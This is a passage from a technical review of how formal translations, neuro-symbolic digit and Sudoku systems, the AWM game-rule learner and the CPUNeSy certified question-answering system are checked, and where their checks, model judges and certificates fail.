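The numerical check can also show that the source itself is false. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests translations of textbook statements into Lean, includes a statement that claims a bound for a whole class of functions. For eᶻ, one case of the bound requires a constant C such that |z| ≤ C|z|² whenever |z| ≤ 1. At z = 0.01, C must be at least 100, and at z = 0.0001 it must be at least 10,000, so no constant works. The Lean translation was faithful to this false claim. Every model-based method in the comparison accepted the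 translation, and only the numerical check flagged it.

Mei and Douglas compared their combined checks with single model judges on three datasets. The main figure in each cell is the share of accepted statements labelled incorrect. The figure in brackets is the share of statements labelled correct that the method flagged.

| Method | DLMF statements | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
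| Combined checks | 4.8% (45.1%) | 1.9% (38.4%) | 9.2% (14.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% (17.6%) | 4.4% (11.4%) | 14.8% (8.0%) |
| Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% (12.1%) | 9.2% (3.3%) | 21.4% (0.6%) |

The combined checks accept fewer wrong statements but flag many more that the datasets label correct. Some of these flags are justified. In *Beyond Compilation*, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and expert review traced all 41 flags to real defects, mostly in the source text.

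The mechanical checks helped much less in finding errors already labelled in the dataset. GPT-5.5 alone caught 96 of the 106 labelled errors in *Beyond Compilation*. Direct judging and back-translation together caught 101, and the mechanical checks added only one or two. They were useful mainly for finding errors that the people and models labelling the data had missed.

### Equivalence with a reference

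If people have already written a trusted formal version, a program can try to prove that a new translation is equivalent to it, but any mistake in the trusted version will affect the result. *SemantEq* (2026) tests an equivalence checker on ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 pairs that people had labelled as faithful or not. Reviewers of the test pairs changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent. They re-examined 88 of these because the checker had failed to confirm equivalence, so those corrections could only improve its score. A person made every final decision, and the paper reports results for both the original and corrected labels.

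Provable equivalence is also too weak a test on its own, because any two provable statements imply each other. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 is provably equivalent to the theorem about maxima. A useful test has to limit the means of proof so that the prover cannot just prove each statement separately.

This difficulty affects the definition in *The Faithfulness Gap*. Mohammad and Sheikh recognise that one English statement N can have several good translations. They therefore imagine a probability distribution D_N over all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept. A candidate F is ε-faithful if

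Pr_{I∼D_N}[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε,

where T is Lean with its mathematical library. In words, F must be provably equivalent to a randomly chosen acceptable translation I with probability at least 1 − ε. But the faithful and swapped versions of the theorem about maxima are both provable in T, so they are equivalent. The definition therefore classifies the swapped version as perfectly faithful, although the paper presents it as an example of an unfaithful translation.

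### How the probes work

Nobody can write out D_N, so the method tests F with probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from it. A program first alters the English statement in a specific way, for example by dropping an assumption. A language model then writes probes that distinguish the altered statement from the original, and another model formalizes them. Lean has 30 seconds per query to find out whether F implies a probe or a probe implies F. The score is

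E(F, N) = 1 − (weight of probes with an unexpected result) / (total weight of probes).

A score of at least 0.93 means "accept", one from 0.78 up to 0.93 means "review", and anything lower means "reject". With 32 equally weighted probes, two unexpected results give 0.94, three give 0.91 and eight give 0.75.

The time limit matters because a perfect prover with unlimited time would get the same result for every true theorem on every probe, since all provable statements are equivalent. In practice, the test measures how easily Lean can derive one statement from another. That may be a good sign of shared meaning, but the paper's theorem on detecting errors assumes that Lean finds every implication that holds among the chosen probes.

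Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on DriftBench, a benchmark they built by altering Lean statements with fixed rules. They give its size as 2,183 pairs, although their breakdown adds up to 2,132. With thresholds that flag no more than about 3% of faithful statements, the methods detected these shares of the unfaithful ones:

| Method | Unfaithful statements detected |
|---|---|
| Type-checking | 11.4% |
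| Provability | 41.2% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| Model judge | 63.3% |
| Probes | 89.6% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 41.2% to type-checking, but the results attribute it to provability. The 89.6% may also be too high, because the probes target the same kinds of error that the rules introduced. A separate set of 384 model-written translations provides better evidence. On that set, the probes agreed with expert labels at 0.77, compared with 0.58 for a model judge and 0.81 between the two experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

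The claimed 47% reduction in unfaithful outputs, from 19.4% to 10.3%, comes from using the score during translation. The system generates four candidates, keeps the one with the highest score, and can try again with a failed probe as a hint. The result is less convincing if the labels for the new outputs relied on the score, because choosing outputs with high scores would then automatically lower the measured error rate.

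One of the paper's case studies also contains a mistake. The source states that a group homomorphism (a map that preserves the group's operation) is injective (never sends two different elements to the same place) if only the identity maps to the identity. The candidate replaces groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and this version is false. For example, the map from strings of letters to their lengths sends only the empty string to 0, but it sends both "a" and "b" to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh call the replacement a change of convention that no probe can detect, but a probe based on this example could expose the error.

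### Judging phrase by phrase

A model judge that reads both texts needs neither probes nor a reference. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use one to decide when a Lean result counts as evidence about a step in a written proof. The model scores how well the Lean statement preserves the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning, and the system combines the scores as

S = √(S_prem · S_conc) · S_hol.

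If a translation loses one of four premises and everything else scores 1, S is still 0.87, so detecting the loss depends largely on whether the overall score also falls. With GPT-5.4, the system located the first error, or recognised that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72.3% when the model judged directly. This improvement also reflects other parts of the system, such as dividing proofs into smaller steps, so it does not measure how accurate the faithfulness score is.

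*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges in more detail. Its benchmark, FaithAlign, has 460 items, 296 of them unfaithful. Four experts took about eight person-months to draw 4,982 links between phrases in the source and pieces of Lean code, and to label each one faithful or unfaithful. If the Lean code omits a condition, the link for that condition has nothing on the Lean side.

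One textbook exercise concerns vector spaces over the real or complex numbers, but its Lean version in ProofNet covers only the complex case. The exercise itself doesn't mention the numbers, which the book specifies earlier. ProofNet released this version as correct, but the experts behind a later edition of ProofNet rejected it.

A companion set of 146 items omits the surrounding text and any stated assumptions. Without them, 85 of the items have more than one reasonable reading, so the correct verdict for those items is "undecidable". The table gives results for all eight models. Defect F1 combines the share of defects a model finds with the share of its reported defects that are real, and gives partial credit when the reported location is imprecise.

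| Model | Defect F1 | Undecidable items recognised | Same items judged correctly with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.8% | 28.2% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% | 16.5% | 93.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.7% | 8.6% | 94.9% |
| Opus 5 | 31.9% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 26.4% | 1.6% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.7% | 25.9% | 63.1% |
| GLM-5 | 13.5% | 14.5% | 65.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7.1% | 1.6% | 82.4% |

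GPT-6 Astra is much better at deciding whether a statement is faithful than at identifying what makes it unfaithful. Its verdicts on the 460 full-context items were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful ones, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Strict scoring explains some of these misses, since models often merge several phrases into one link. A more lenient rule raises the last two figures to 39.2% and 9.8%. A verdict is enough to block an unfaithful statement, but someone who repairs only the reported defects will often need to check the statement again.

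Astra also often misses the ambiguity in undecidable items. One is Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The Lean version includes equilateral triangles, so it is faithful if "isosceles" means at least two equal sides, but not if it means exactly two. Without a definition, Astra called it faithful in all three attempts. On 52 of the 85 items, Astra judged both readings correctly every time the context specified which one applied, but never noticed the ambiguity when the context didn't. A translator and a judge that make the same unstated assumption will therefore agree.

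The labels do not always indicate a harmful error. If "isosceles" means exactly two equal sides, the Lean theorem is more general than the source, but it still implies everything the source claims.

### Who checks the judge?

A sceptic can object that a learned judge of meaning needs another judge to check it, and so on without end. Probes and back-translations have the same problem, since models write them too. Human review ends the sequence but is also fallible. *Beyond Compilation* reports that a majority of its human reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful. Its two-stage review misses about one in six of the errors that people confirm. Claude Opus 5.5, which carries out the first stage, is also one of the models being evaluated.

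No number of tests can prove that a particular formal statement matches its source. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, reach a similar limit when they test whether a Lean proof follows the steps of a written one. They set out five conditions that are necessary but not sufficient, even together. Scripts can check three of them, and human experts must check the other two.

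The objection has less force for error rates, because a review that misses one error in six can still be used to estimate the total. If it finds 50 errors, the true number is probably near 60, provided the miss rate is similar on the new material. Further tests, such as CPUNeSy's comparison of each proposal with its source, can reduce the number of errors even if they are imperfect.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 translations are wrong, and a test accepts 10% of the wrong ones and 80% of the right ones. It accepts 20 wrong translations and 640 right ones, so the share of wrong ones falls from 20% to 3%. A second test with the same rates and independent errors leaves 2 wrong and 512 right, which lowers the share to 0.4%. But if the second test accepts the same 20 wrong translations and rejects a fifth of the remaining right ones, the share rises from 3% to 3.8%.

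Model judges appear to be far from independent. Judges from different companies accepted both formula 7.13.5 and the false bound. Running the same model again also helps little. On average, the eight models in FaithAlign missed 64% of defects in all three attempts.

Numerical and vacuity checks do not judge meaning, so they fail in different ways from checks that do. A counterexample is also a certificate that the formal statement is false. But these checks cannot detect the error when a translation is true, has consistent assumptions and differs from the source only in scope. The exercise about real or complex vector spaces is such a case. A back-translation would correctly describe a theorem about complex spaces, and the judge would have to know the book's earlier definition to see that the real case was missing.

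## Digit puzzles and game models: correct reasoning over wrongly learned symbols

A reviewer can compare a Lean statement with its English source. Some neural-symbolic systems have no source text to compare against, because they start from an image or a game with unknown rules. They have to learn the symbols or rules they reason with, and an error in what they learn can pass the checks, just as a mistranslated theorem can.

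### Sudoku from a photograph

Suppose a system solves Sudoku puzzles from photographs. A neural network reads the printed digits (the givens), and a solver fills the empty cells. A checker then confirms that the grid keeps the givens and that no row, column or box repeats a digit. A 4×4 version with 2×2 boxes is small enough to solve by hand. Here the network misreads the 2 in the top left corner as a 3:

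```
Puzzle      Solution    As read     Output
2 . . .     2 1 3 4     3 . . .     3 1 2 4
. 4 . 1     3 4 2 1     . 4 . 1     2 4 3 1
1 . 4 .     1 2 4 3     1 . 4 .     1 2 4 3
. . . 2     4 3 1 2     . . . 2     4 3 1 2
```

The puzzle in the photograph and the puzzle as the network read it each have exactly one solution. The output obeys every rule and keeps every given digit as the network read it, so the checker accepts it. But four of its cells are wrong for the puzzle in the photograph.

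The rules of Sudoku do expose many misreadings. If the network had read the corner as 1, the first column would contain two 1s, and the solver would find no solution. Of the 18 ways to misread exactly one of the six givens, 14 make the puzzle unsolvable, so the system can abstain. The other four lead to a valid grid, and in each of them the network misreads a given as 3, the only digit missing from the original givens.

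A full-sized puzzle has more digits to misread. If a network reads 99% of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it will read every digit correctly in only 74% of puzzles with 30 givens.

NeurASP, a system that *Position* discusses, works along these lines. Its network gives a probability for each possible digit in an image, and a logic solver applies the rules of Sudoku. A solver with such probabilities can discard a reading that has no solution and try the next most likely one. This would not help with the misread corner if the network gave 3 a higher probability than 2, since both readings have a solution.

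### Three conditions and a fallback

*Position* argues that symbolic checks should take priority over pure learning when someone can specify hard constraints, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences. Part of its evidence is SATNet, a network that learns the rules of Sudoku from examples. SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 givens, like those in its training data, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. NeurASP needed 25 training examples to satisfy the constraints every time, while another network that learns the rules needed 216,000 for comparable results on puzzles like those it was trained on. NeurASP's designers wrote the rules in, so the two systems had different tasks, but *Position* treats that difference as central to its argument.

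Under the paper's fallback rule, a symbolic solver takes over whenever the network's grid fails the check. This works well for a puzzle the user types in, because the checker has the user's own givens.

If x is a photograph, however, the solver g cannot read it, so a network has to supply the givens, which become part of C. With the misread corner, Verify accepts the wrong grid. If f had proposed a faulty grid, the solver would have taken over with the same misread corner and returned the same wrong grid. All three conditions can hold for such a puzzle, so they do not guarantee a correct answer. The checker also needs the givens from a source other than the network, or someone has to measure how often the network reads whole puzzles correctly.

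*Position* acknowledges that NeurASP's perfect record holds "given perceived inputs" and that failures move from solving the puzzle to reading the digits. But it calls a system certified if every output passes a symbolic check, and the photograph system meets that definition. It also recommends that benchmarks report a violation rate, which would be zero here because the wrong grid breaks no rule.

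### Every sum right and every digit wrong

A developer who has labelled images of digits can train the network on them directly, and the network will then misread digits only occasionally. Labels for individual symbols are often expensive, so many systems train the network only on final answers, for example on pairs of digit images labelled with their sum. The network reads the digits, a symbolic program adds them, and training adjusts the network until the sums are correct.

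A neuro-symbolic system can give accurate answers that obey the rules while assigning the wrong meanings to its symbols. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this failure a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) illustrates it with a dataset of handwritten digits that includes the sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets both sums right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6.

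That is not the only shortcut. If the network reads 2 as a, it must read 3 as 5 − a and 4 as 6 − a. With the digits 0 to 9, this leaves six possibilities:

| Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Answer to 2 + 3 | Answer to 2 + 4 | Answer to 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
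| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

All six networks score 100% on the training sums, but only one reads the digits correctly, and the other five misread every digit. The difference appears only on a new combination such as 3 + 4. A checker for the addition would still not reveal it, because the fourth network reads 3 + 4 as 2 + 3 and correctly adds those digits to get 5.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of shortcuts. Let g be a combination of true symbols in the training data, α a way of remapping symbols, and β the program that derives the answer. The number of shortcuts is

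Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1.

The number of shortcuts is the number of remappings that give the right answer on every training combination, minus one for the correct reading. For the three digits, six of the 1,000 remappings fit, so there are five shortcuts.

### Do trained networks take shortcuts?

Training does not necessarily find a shortcut that exists. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on four sums of even digits: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. These four equations in five unknowns have infinitely many real solutions, but only six that use the digits 0 to 9. The networks learned one of the wrong solutions very often, including when they kept old examples and their answers while learning a new task.

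More examples of the same sums would not have helped. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) proves that, in general, correct answers alone cannot identify the correct symbols, because different symbols can lead to the same answer. For example, XOR returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every XOR right, however many examples it is trained on.

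Addition is safer if the training data covers every pair of digits. The example 2 + 2 = 4 forces the network to read 2 as 2, and adding any other digit to itself does the same for that digit. Marconato and colleagues note that this coverage rules out all shortcuts if the network reads each image separately. A network that processes both images together could still swap the two digits, since their order does not affect the sum.

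*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If two labels must add up to 3, swapping 1 and 2 still satisfies the rule. Similarly, Marconato and colleagues point out that a driving system with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" can confuse the two and still stop at the right times. But if an ambulance reuses the network with a rule that permits crossing red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would also be unreliable, because it would concern whatever the network labels a pedestrian.

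### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the example with 2, 3 and 4, labelled images of 2 would be enough, because the sums then determine the other two digits. In the worst case, though, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of symbols, and each added yes-or-no symbol doubles the number of combinations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a version that needs fewer labels because it compares each image with a few labelled examples of each symbol. It works only if images of the same symbol form clusters. In Marconato and colleagues' overview, both methods prevent every shortcut on tests with digits and simple shapes, but neither does on a driving dataset.

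Developers can also add tasks that use the same symbols. Suppose the network must also get the products 2 · 3 = 6 and 2 · 4 = 8 right. The first product allows the digit 2 to be read only as 2 or 3, and the second only as 2 or 4, so only the correct reading fits both. A task that asks which digit is larger would be less useful, because a network that read 2 as 0 or 1 would still give the right answers.

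The extra task needs careful checking because it can still allow wrong readings of the digits. Marconato and colleagues claim that if a network trained on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 is also trained on the products, only the intended reading remains. This is wrong, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and one that swaps 2 and 3 still gets a sum of 5 and a product of 6. Products settle the earlier example only because the digit 2 appears in both of its sums.

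One remedy that needs no extra labels is to require that the network's symbols contain enough information to reconstruct the image. This penalises a network that reads both 2 and 4 as 3, but not one that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 4 and 5, because each digit still has its own symbol. In a three-bit XOR experiment in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, the network still learned a shortcut despite this requirement.

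Uncertainty estimates leave the shortcuts in place but warn the user about them. One method, bears, trains several networks together in a way that favors different shortcuts. If the networks disagree about a digit, the user knows not to trust their readings of it. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough in practice.

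A single network that treats its digits as independent cannot express this uncertainty without making mistakes. If it gives equal weight to the correct reading of 2 and 3 and to the swapped one, half the time it will combine a digit from one reading with a digit from the other and output 4 or 6 instead of 5. Each network in bears uses one consistent reading, so the sums stay correct.

### Learning the rules of a game

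*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AWM, that learns rules instead of digits. It plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose players start without knowing the rules or the goal. A language model plays and writes each suspected rule as a Python function that classifies a recorded move as consistent with the rule, inconsistent with it, or outside its scope. The system blocks further moves while any rule contradicts the record. It then merges overlapping rules, translates the result into Lean and proves theorems about it.

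In one game, buttons move coloured tiles around a board, and the player has to get a yellow tile into a marked slot. AWM learned that every button only rearranges the tiles, so no sequence of presses can change the number of tiles of each colour. When Pan and colleagues recoloured the only yellow tile, AWM could prove that the level had become impossible.

Rules that fit the recorded moves can still be wrong, just as a system can get its training sums right while misreading the digits. In the game ls20, the rules that AWM wrote during play contradicted no recorded move but rejected 30–33% of valid moves on new screens. Two of the rules deducted energy for bumping into a wall only on the two levels where AWM had recorded such a bump. After AWM simplified and generalised its rules, they accepted more than 99% of the valid moves.

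### Certificates of impossibility

Some levels are impossible only because the player's budget is too small. To prove this, AWM uses a function V that gives each state w a lower limit on the remaining cost. The certificate is valid if

V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′)

for every legal action a that leads from w to w′, and V is at most 0 at the goal. Adding up these inequalities along any winning route shows that the route costs at least V(w₀), where w₀ is the starting state. If V(w₀) exceeds the budget, no route can win. As with Farkas certificates, the checker only has to test the inequalities.

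Suppose the only exit in the learned rules is three steps away, and each step uses 1 unit of the budget. A certificate that sets V to the number of steps left proves that a budget of 2 is too small. If the real game also has a side door one step away, the certificate is still valid for the learned rules, but its conclusion is false for the game.

Pan and colleagues tested this on two levels of a game in which a block casts spells and collects fuel. They set the budgets to 18 and 35, one unit below the true minimum costs, which they had found by exhaustive search. AWM made three runs on each level, and all six ended with a proof that Lean's kernel accepted, but only four had the right minimum cost. One run put the first level's minimum at 20 instead of 19 because AWM had not learned that the block collects fuel when it grows onto the fuel. The run correctly concluded that the level can't be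 won with a budget of 18, but its proof also ruled out a win with 19, which is possible. The other mistaken run put the second level's minimum at 47 instead of 36.

After being told only that a lower minimum for winning existed, AWM corrected both sets of rules and proved the right minimums. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, without AWM, produced no such proofs in 12 runs. This is little evidence about whether they could, because only the AWM runs were prompted for a Lean proof, according to the published prompts.

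Pan and colleagues then used the game's own program to test whether the final proofs held for the real game. Five did, some after the team had extended the certificates to cover moves that the learned rules left out. The sixth had the right minimum, 19, but its proof depended on a false rule that let the block collect fuel in a place where the game does not allow it.

### Planting errors on purpose

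To measure what their checks could detect, Pan and colleagues planted 48 errors in three game models with 869, 2,675 and 3,502 states. They compared a Python program that checks certificates with a procedure that uses Lean and includes a separate audit of the theorem statements.

| Planted error | Python checker | Lean and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Python and Lean versions of the rules differ | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
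| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6, flagged by the audit |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or model version | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Both methods caught every invalid certificate, including nine that would have supported false conclusions about the game. The Lean procedure also caught errors in how the certificate connects to the theorem, such as a bound in the wrong direction. The kernel accepts vacuous theorems, so the audit had to find those.

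The Lean procedure caught half of the 48 errors, but Pan and colleagues chose how many of each kind to plant, so this is not an estimate of how many real errors it would catch. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of reliability. The zeros are more informative, despite the small samples, because neither method compares the rules with the game. A larger test with the same kinds of error should therefore give the same result.

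### Using a proof to find a wrong rule

Finding a wrong rule requires playing the game, and a proof can suggest where to look. Pan and colleagues took correct models of the two budget levels and made one rule wrong, in 14 different ways for the first level and seven for the second. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the faulty model and a valid proof based on it. The task was to find a move for which the model and the game disagreed, with at most 50 actions on the first level and 5,000 on the second. They tried each error three times:

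| Help with the search | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 12 of 42 | 0 of 21 |
| The rules and the evidence for them | 16 of 42 | 1 of 21 |
| Also a list of the rules that the proof uses | 29 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The faulty rule's name | 30 of 42 | 5 of 21 |

On the first level, the list of rules helped almost as much as naming the faulty one, probably because it directed the search to the rules the conclusion depended on. On the second level, most searches failed even when Claude knew which rule was wrong, because it still had to reach a position where the error made a difference.

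## CPUNeSy: certified answers in law, medicine and mathematics

AWM had to learn the rules of its games by playing, but in law and medicine people have usually written the rules down already. The harder task is to work out which facts in a document the rules apply to. *CPUNeSy* describes a question-answering system for this task. A language model reads a story, a contract or a clinical note and writes down facts, and an ordinary program applies fixed rules to derive the answer. A gate between the model and the program controls which of the model's statements may become premises.

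### Facts, rules and the gate

A fact in CPUNeSy is about particular things, for example that Chen refuses to sign a certain contract. The rules are Horn rules, which have any number of conditions but only one conclusion, as in "if A, B and C, then D". The program applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it derives nothing new.

The gate has a source mode for premises and a derived mode for conclusions. In source mode, it rejects any fact or rule that is malformed or unsupported by the source text, and it records the evidence for everything it admits. In derived mode, it requires a complete derivation that starts from admitted premises and contains no circular steps. It checks every step and rejects derivations whose longest chain of rules exceeds a fixed limit.

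If a conclusion passes, the gate issues a certificate that contains:

- the derivation, with every fact and rule it uses
- its depth
- its dependencies, which are all the source premises behind it, including those it uses indirectly
- the log of the program that checked the steps

If a legislature repeals an article and the operator withdraws the corresponding rule, the system uses the dependencies to find and delete every stored conclusion that relied on that rule.

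### One contract question

*CPUNeSy* traces a question from L1-HARD, a set of 240 problems in Chinese contract law. Chen and Zhou sign a subscription form, promising to enter into a full service contract within thirty days. When the thirty days are up, Chen backs out without good reason. The question is whether Zhou can claim damages for breach of this preliminary contract.

The model turns the story into four facts:

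1. The document is a subscription, order or booking form.
2. It contains an agreement to conclude a contract in future.
3. It identifies the parties and the subject.
4. Chen refuses to conclude the main contract.

The program then applies three rules:

| Line | Conclusion | Follows from | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The form is a preliminary contract. | 1, 2, 3 | Judicial Interpretation, art. 6 |
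| 6 | Chen has failed in the duty to conclude the contract. | 4, 5 | Judicial Interpretation, art. 7 |
| 7 | The other party may claim against Chen for breach. | 5, 6 | Civil Code, art. 495 |

The system runs the model twice on each question and abstains if the results disagree. Here both runs produced the same four facts, so it answered "yes", which is correct. The derivation has depth 3, and a checker needs no legal knowledge to confirm it, because each rule's conditions appear in earlier lines.

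The table was reconstructed from the stored facts and the fixed rules. Some parts of the experimental software did not save a complete certificate for every question, so an outside auditor could not rerun a checker on all the original certificates. The rules are also translations. The legal collection has 503 rules covering 200 articles, and even a perfect derivation would be misleading if the rule for article 495 misstated the article.

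### What the model may not write

Suppose the model's own answer is that Zhou should win, and it writes line 7 as a fact. The program would have nothing left to derive and would return "yes" with a one-line proof, much as a Lean file can "prove" a theorem by declaring it an axiom. CPUNeSy prevents this by letting the model state facts only with predicates that never appear as the conclusion of a rule. Lines 5, 6 and 7 are conclusions of rules, so the gate would reject any of them as a fact. The paper proves that this safeguard works whatever the model proposes.

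The restriction does not prevent the model from misreading a fact. Suppose in another story Chen asks for one more week and the model records this as a refusal. Line 4 would still use a permitted predicate, and the same three rules would still lead to "yes". As with the misread digit in the gcd example, the certificate would be valid but the answer would be wrong.

The experiments give some support for the restriction. When the model could use any predicate, 20 of its 477 accepted readings of L1-HARD stories led to wrong answers, and some of these readings asserted the conclusion itself. With the restricted vocabulary, the system answered 233 questions and got none wrong. If the questions are a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.3%.

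However, only an instruction in the prompt restricted the vocabulary in those runs. The program would have accepted any predicate, but the model happened to use only permitted ones. The researchers later replayed the recorded facts through a real barrier, and the answers did not change. They also inserted the target conclusion into 120 problems, and the barrier rejected it every time. This test shows only that the code works as written, because the barrier is designed to reject everything outside a list.

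### The soundness theorem

The main theorem of *CPUNeSy* assumes that the source checker is sound, so that it admits only what the source supports, and that the step checker is sound. Under these assumptions:

- every stored premise has a record of its support that someone can recheck
- every certified conclusion follows from the current premises, within the depth limit
- withdrawing a source premise removes every stored conclusion that depends on it

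Soundness is a realistic goal for the step checker, because matching a Horn rule against a list of facts is mechanical. The source checker, however, has to compare a formal fact with ordinary language. On L1-HARD, the checks cover only the vocabulary, the form of the facts and whether both runs lead to the same answer. For contracts, a language model rereads the document. The paper does not show that any of its natural-language checkers is sound, but measures the remaining errors. If the source checker is unsound, every premise still has a record and every conclusion still follows from the premises, but a premise's record may document a misreading of the source.

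### How much came from execution

The tests used five sets of questions: L1-HARD, two sets on mathematics, one on real contracts and one on medical calculations. The mathematical questions ask whether a result follows from given premises through a chain of recorded lemmas. The lemmas in M-HARD come from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library for the proof assistant Isabelle, and those in LD-MH come from Lean's Mathlib.

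The table shows full-pool accuracy, which counts every abstention as an error. The baseline is the language model's best configuration without the program.

| Questions and model | Baseline | Program, one run | CPUNeSy, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-HARD, K3 | 87.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| M-HARD, K3 | 60.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| LD-MH, Seed 2.0 Lite | 51.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 35.0 points is the difference between 95.5% and 60.5% on M-HARD, where the baseline had up to about three times its usual reasoning budget. A single run with the program but no certificate gained 36.0 points, so execution produced the entire improvement and the further controls reduced the gain by one point. The gap on LD-MH is larger, but only against baselines with the usual budget.

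The mathematical gains are less surprising given that the program follows links that are already recorded, while the language model has to reconstruct them. The paper stresses that this is not a test of finding proofs. L1-HARD is closer to the intended use. In half of its questions, one link in the chain is missing, so the claim fails. The model with retrieved legal text got 75.8% of these right, and the program got 99.2%. In each of the 12 baseline failures that the researchers examined, the model had skipped exactly one intermediate step.

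On L1-HARD, the second run reduced wrong answers from two to none, but it also reduced right answers from 237 to 233 and doubled the number of tokens. With so few errors, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. *CPUNeSy* therefore presents certification as a way to control which answers reach the user, not to raise accuracy.

The main results also include seven rival systems, one of which scores 0% on contracts. According to the appendix, the rivals' scores come from different data splits and model settings, and it is unclear from the records whether a zero means wrong answers or output that a solver could not read. These scores are therefore weak evidence that CPUNeSy is better than its rivals.

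### When both runs misread the same clause

Running a model twice catches slips, which are errors that occur in one run but not the other. A bias is an error that the model makes every time because something in the text or vocabulary misleads it. In the paper's voting bound, β is the fraction of questions on which the runs share a misreading. As the number of runs grows, majority voting removes the slips, but the error rate levels off near β.

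The table below uses yes-or-no questions and error rates of 5%. In the second column, each run independently errs on 5% of questions. In the third, all runs share a misreading on 5% of questions and make no other errors. In the last, all runs share a misreading on 5% of questions, and each independently errs on 5% of the rest.

| Runs | Independent slips | Shared misreading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
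| 1 | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 5% | 5.0% |

The contrast is similar for CPUNeSy, which answers only when two runs agree. If the runs make independent errors, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions, and the system abstains on 9.5%. If they share a misreading, the system is wrong on 5% and never abstains, so agreement between the runs would not make an answer more likely to be correct.

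The bound, β + e^(−2kd²), is weak for a system with only two runs. Here k is the number of runs and d is how far each run's accuracy on the other questions exceeds one half. Since d is at most ½, the second term is at least 37% when k is 2. It is also impossible to tell from two runs how large β is.

Five models that worked on L1-HARD with the same prompts and program differed sharply:

| Model | Baseline | Program, one run | CPUNeSy, two runs | Right among answered |
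|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | 87.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 100% |
| K2.6 | 88.3% | 96.3% | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.9% | 96.2% | 92.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.0% | 84.6% | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 84.6% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

For DeepSeek-chat, a single run was right on 83.3% of all questions. Requiring two runs to agree made the system abstain on 8.3% of them, yet only 83.6% of the remaining answers were right. The second run mostly repeated the first one's mistakes. The same thing happened with Seed on LD-MH, where adding a second run removed three right answers and left the number of wrong ones at 12. *CPUNeSy* classifies the errors of Qwen and DeepSeek as mainly bias and those of the other three models as mainly slips. This classification was made after the results were known, so the table illustrates the bound but does not test it.

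Using a different company's model for the second run may help less than hoped. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. On average, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between three Gemini models. Weaker open-weight models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones but made more errors overall.

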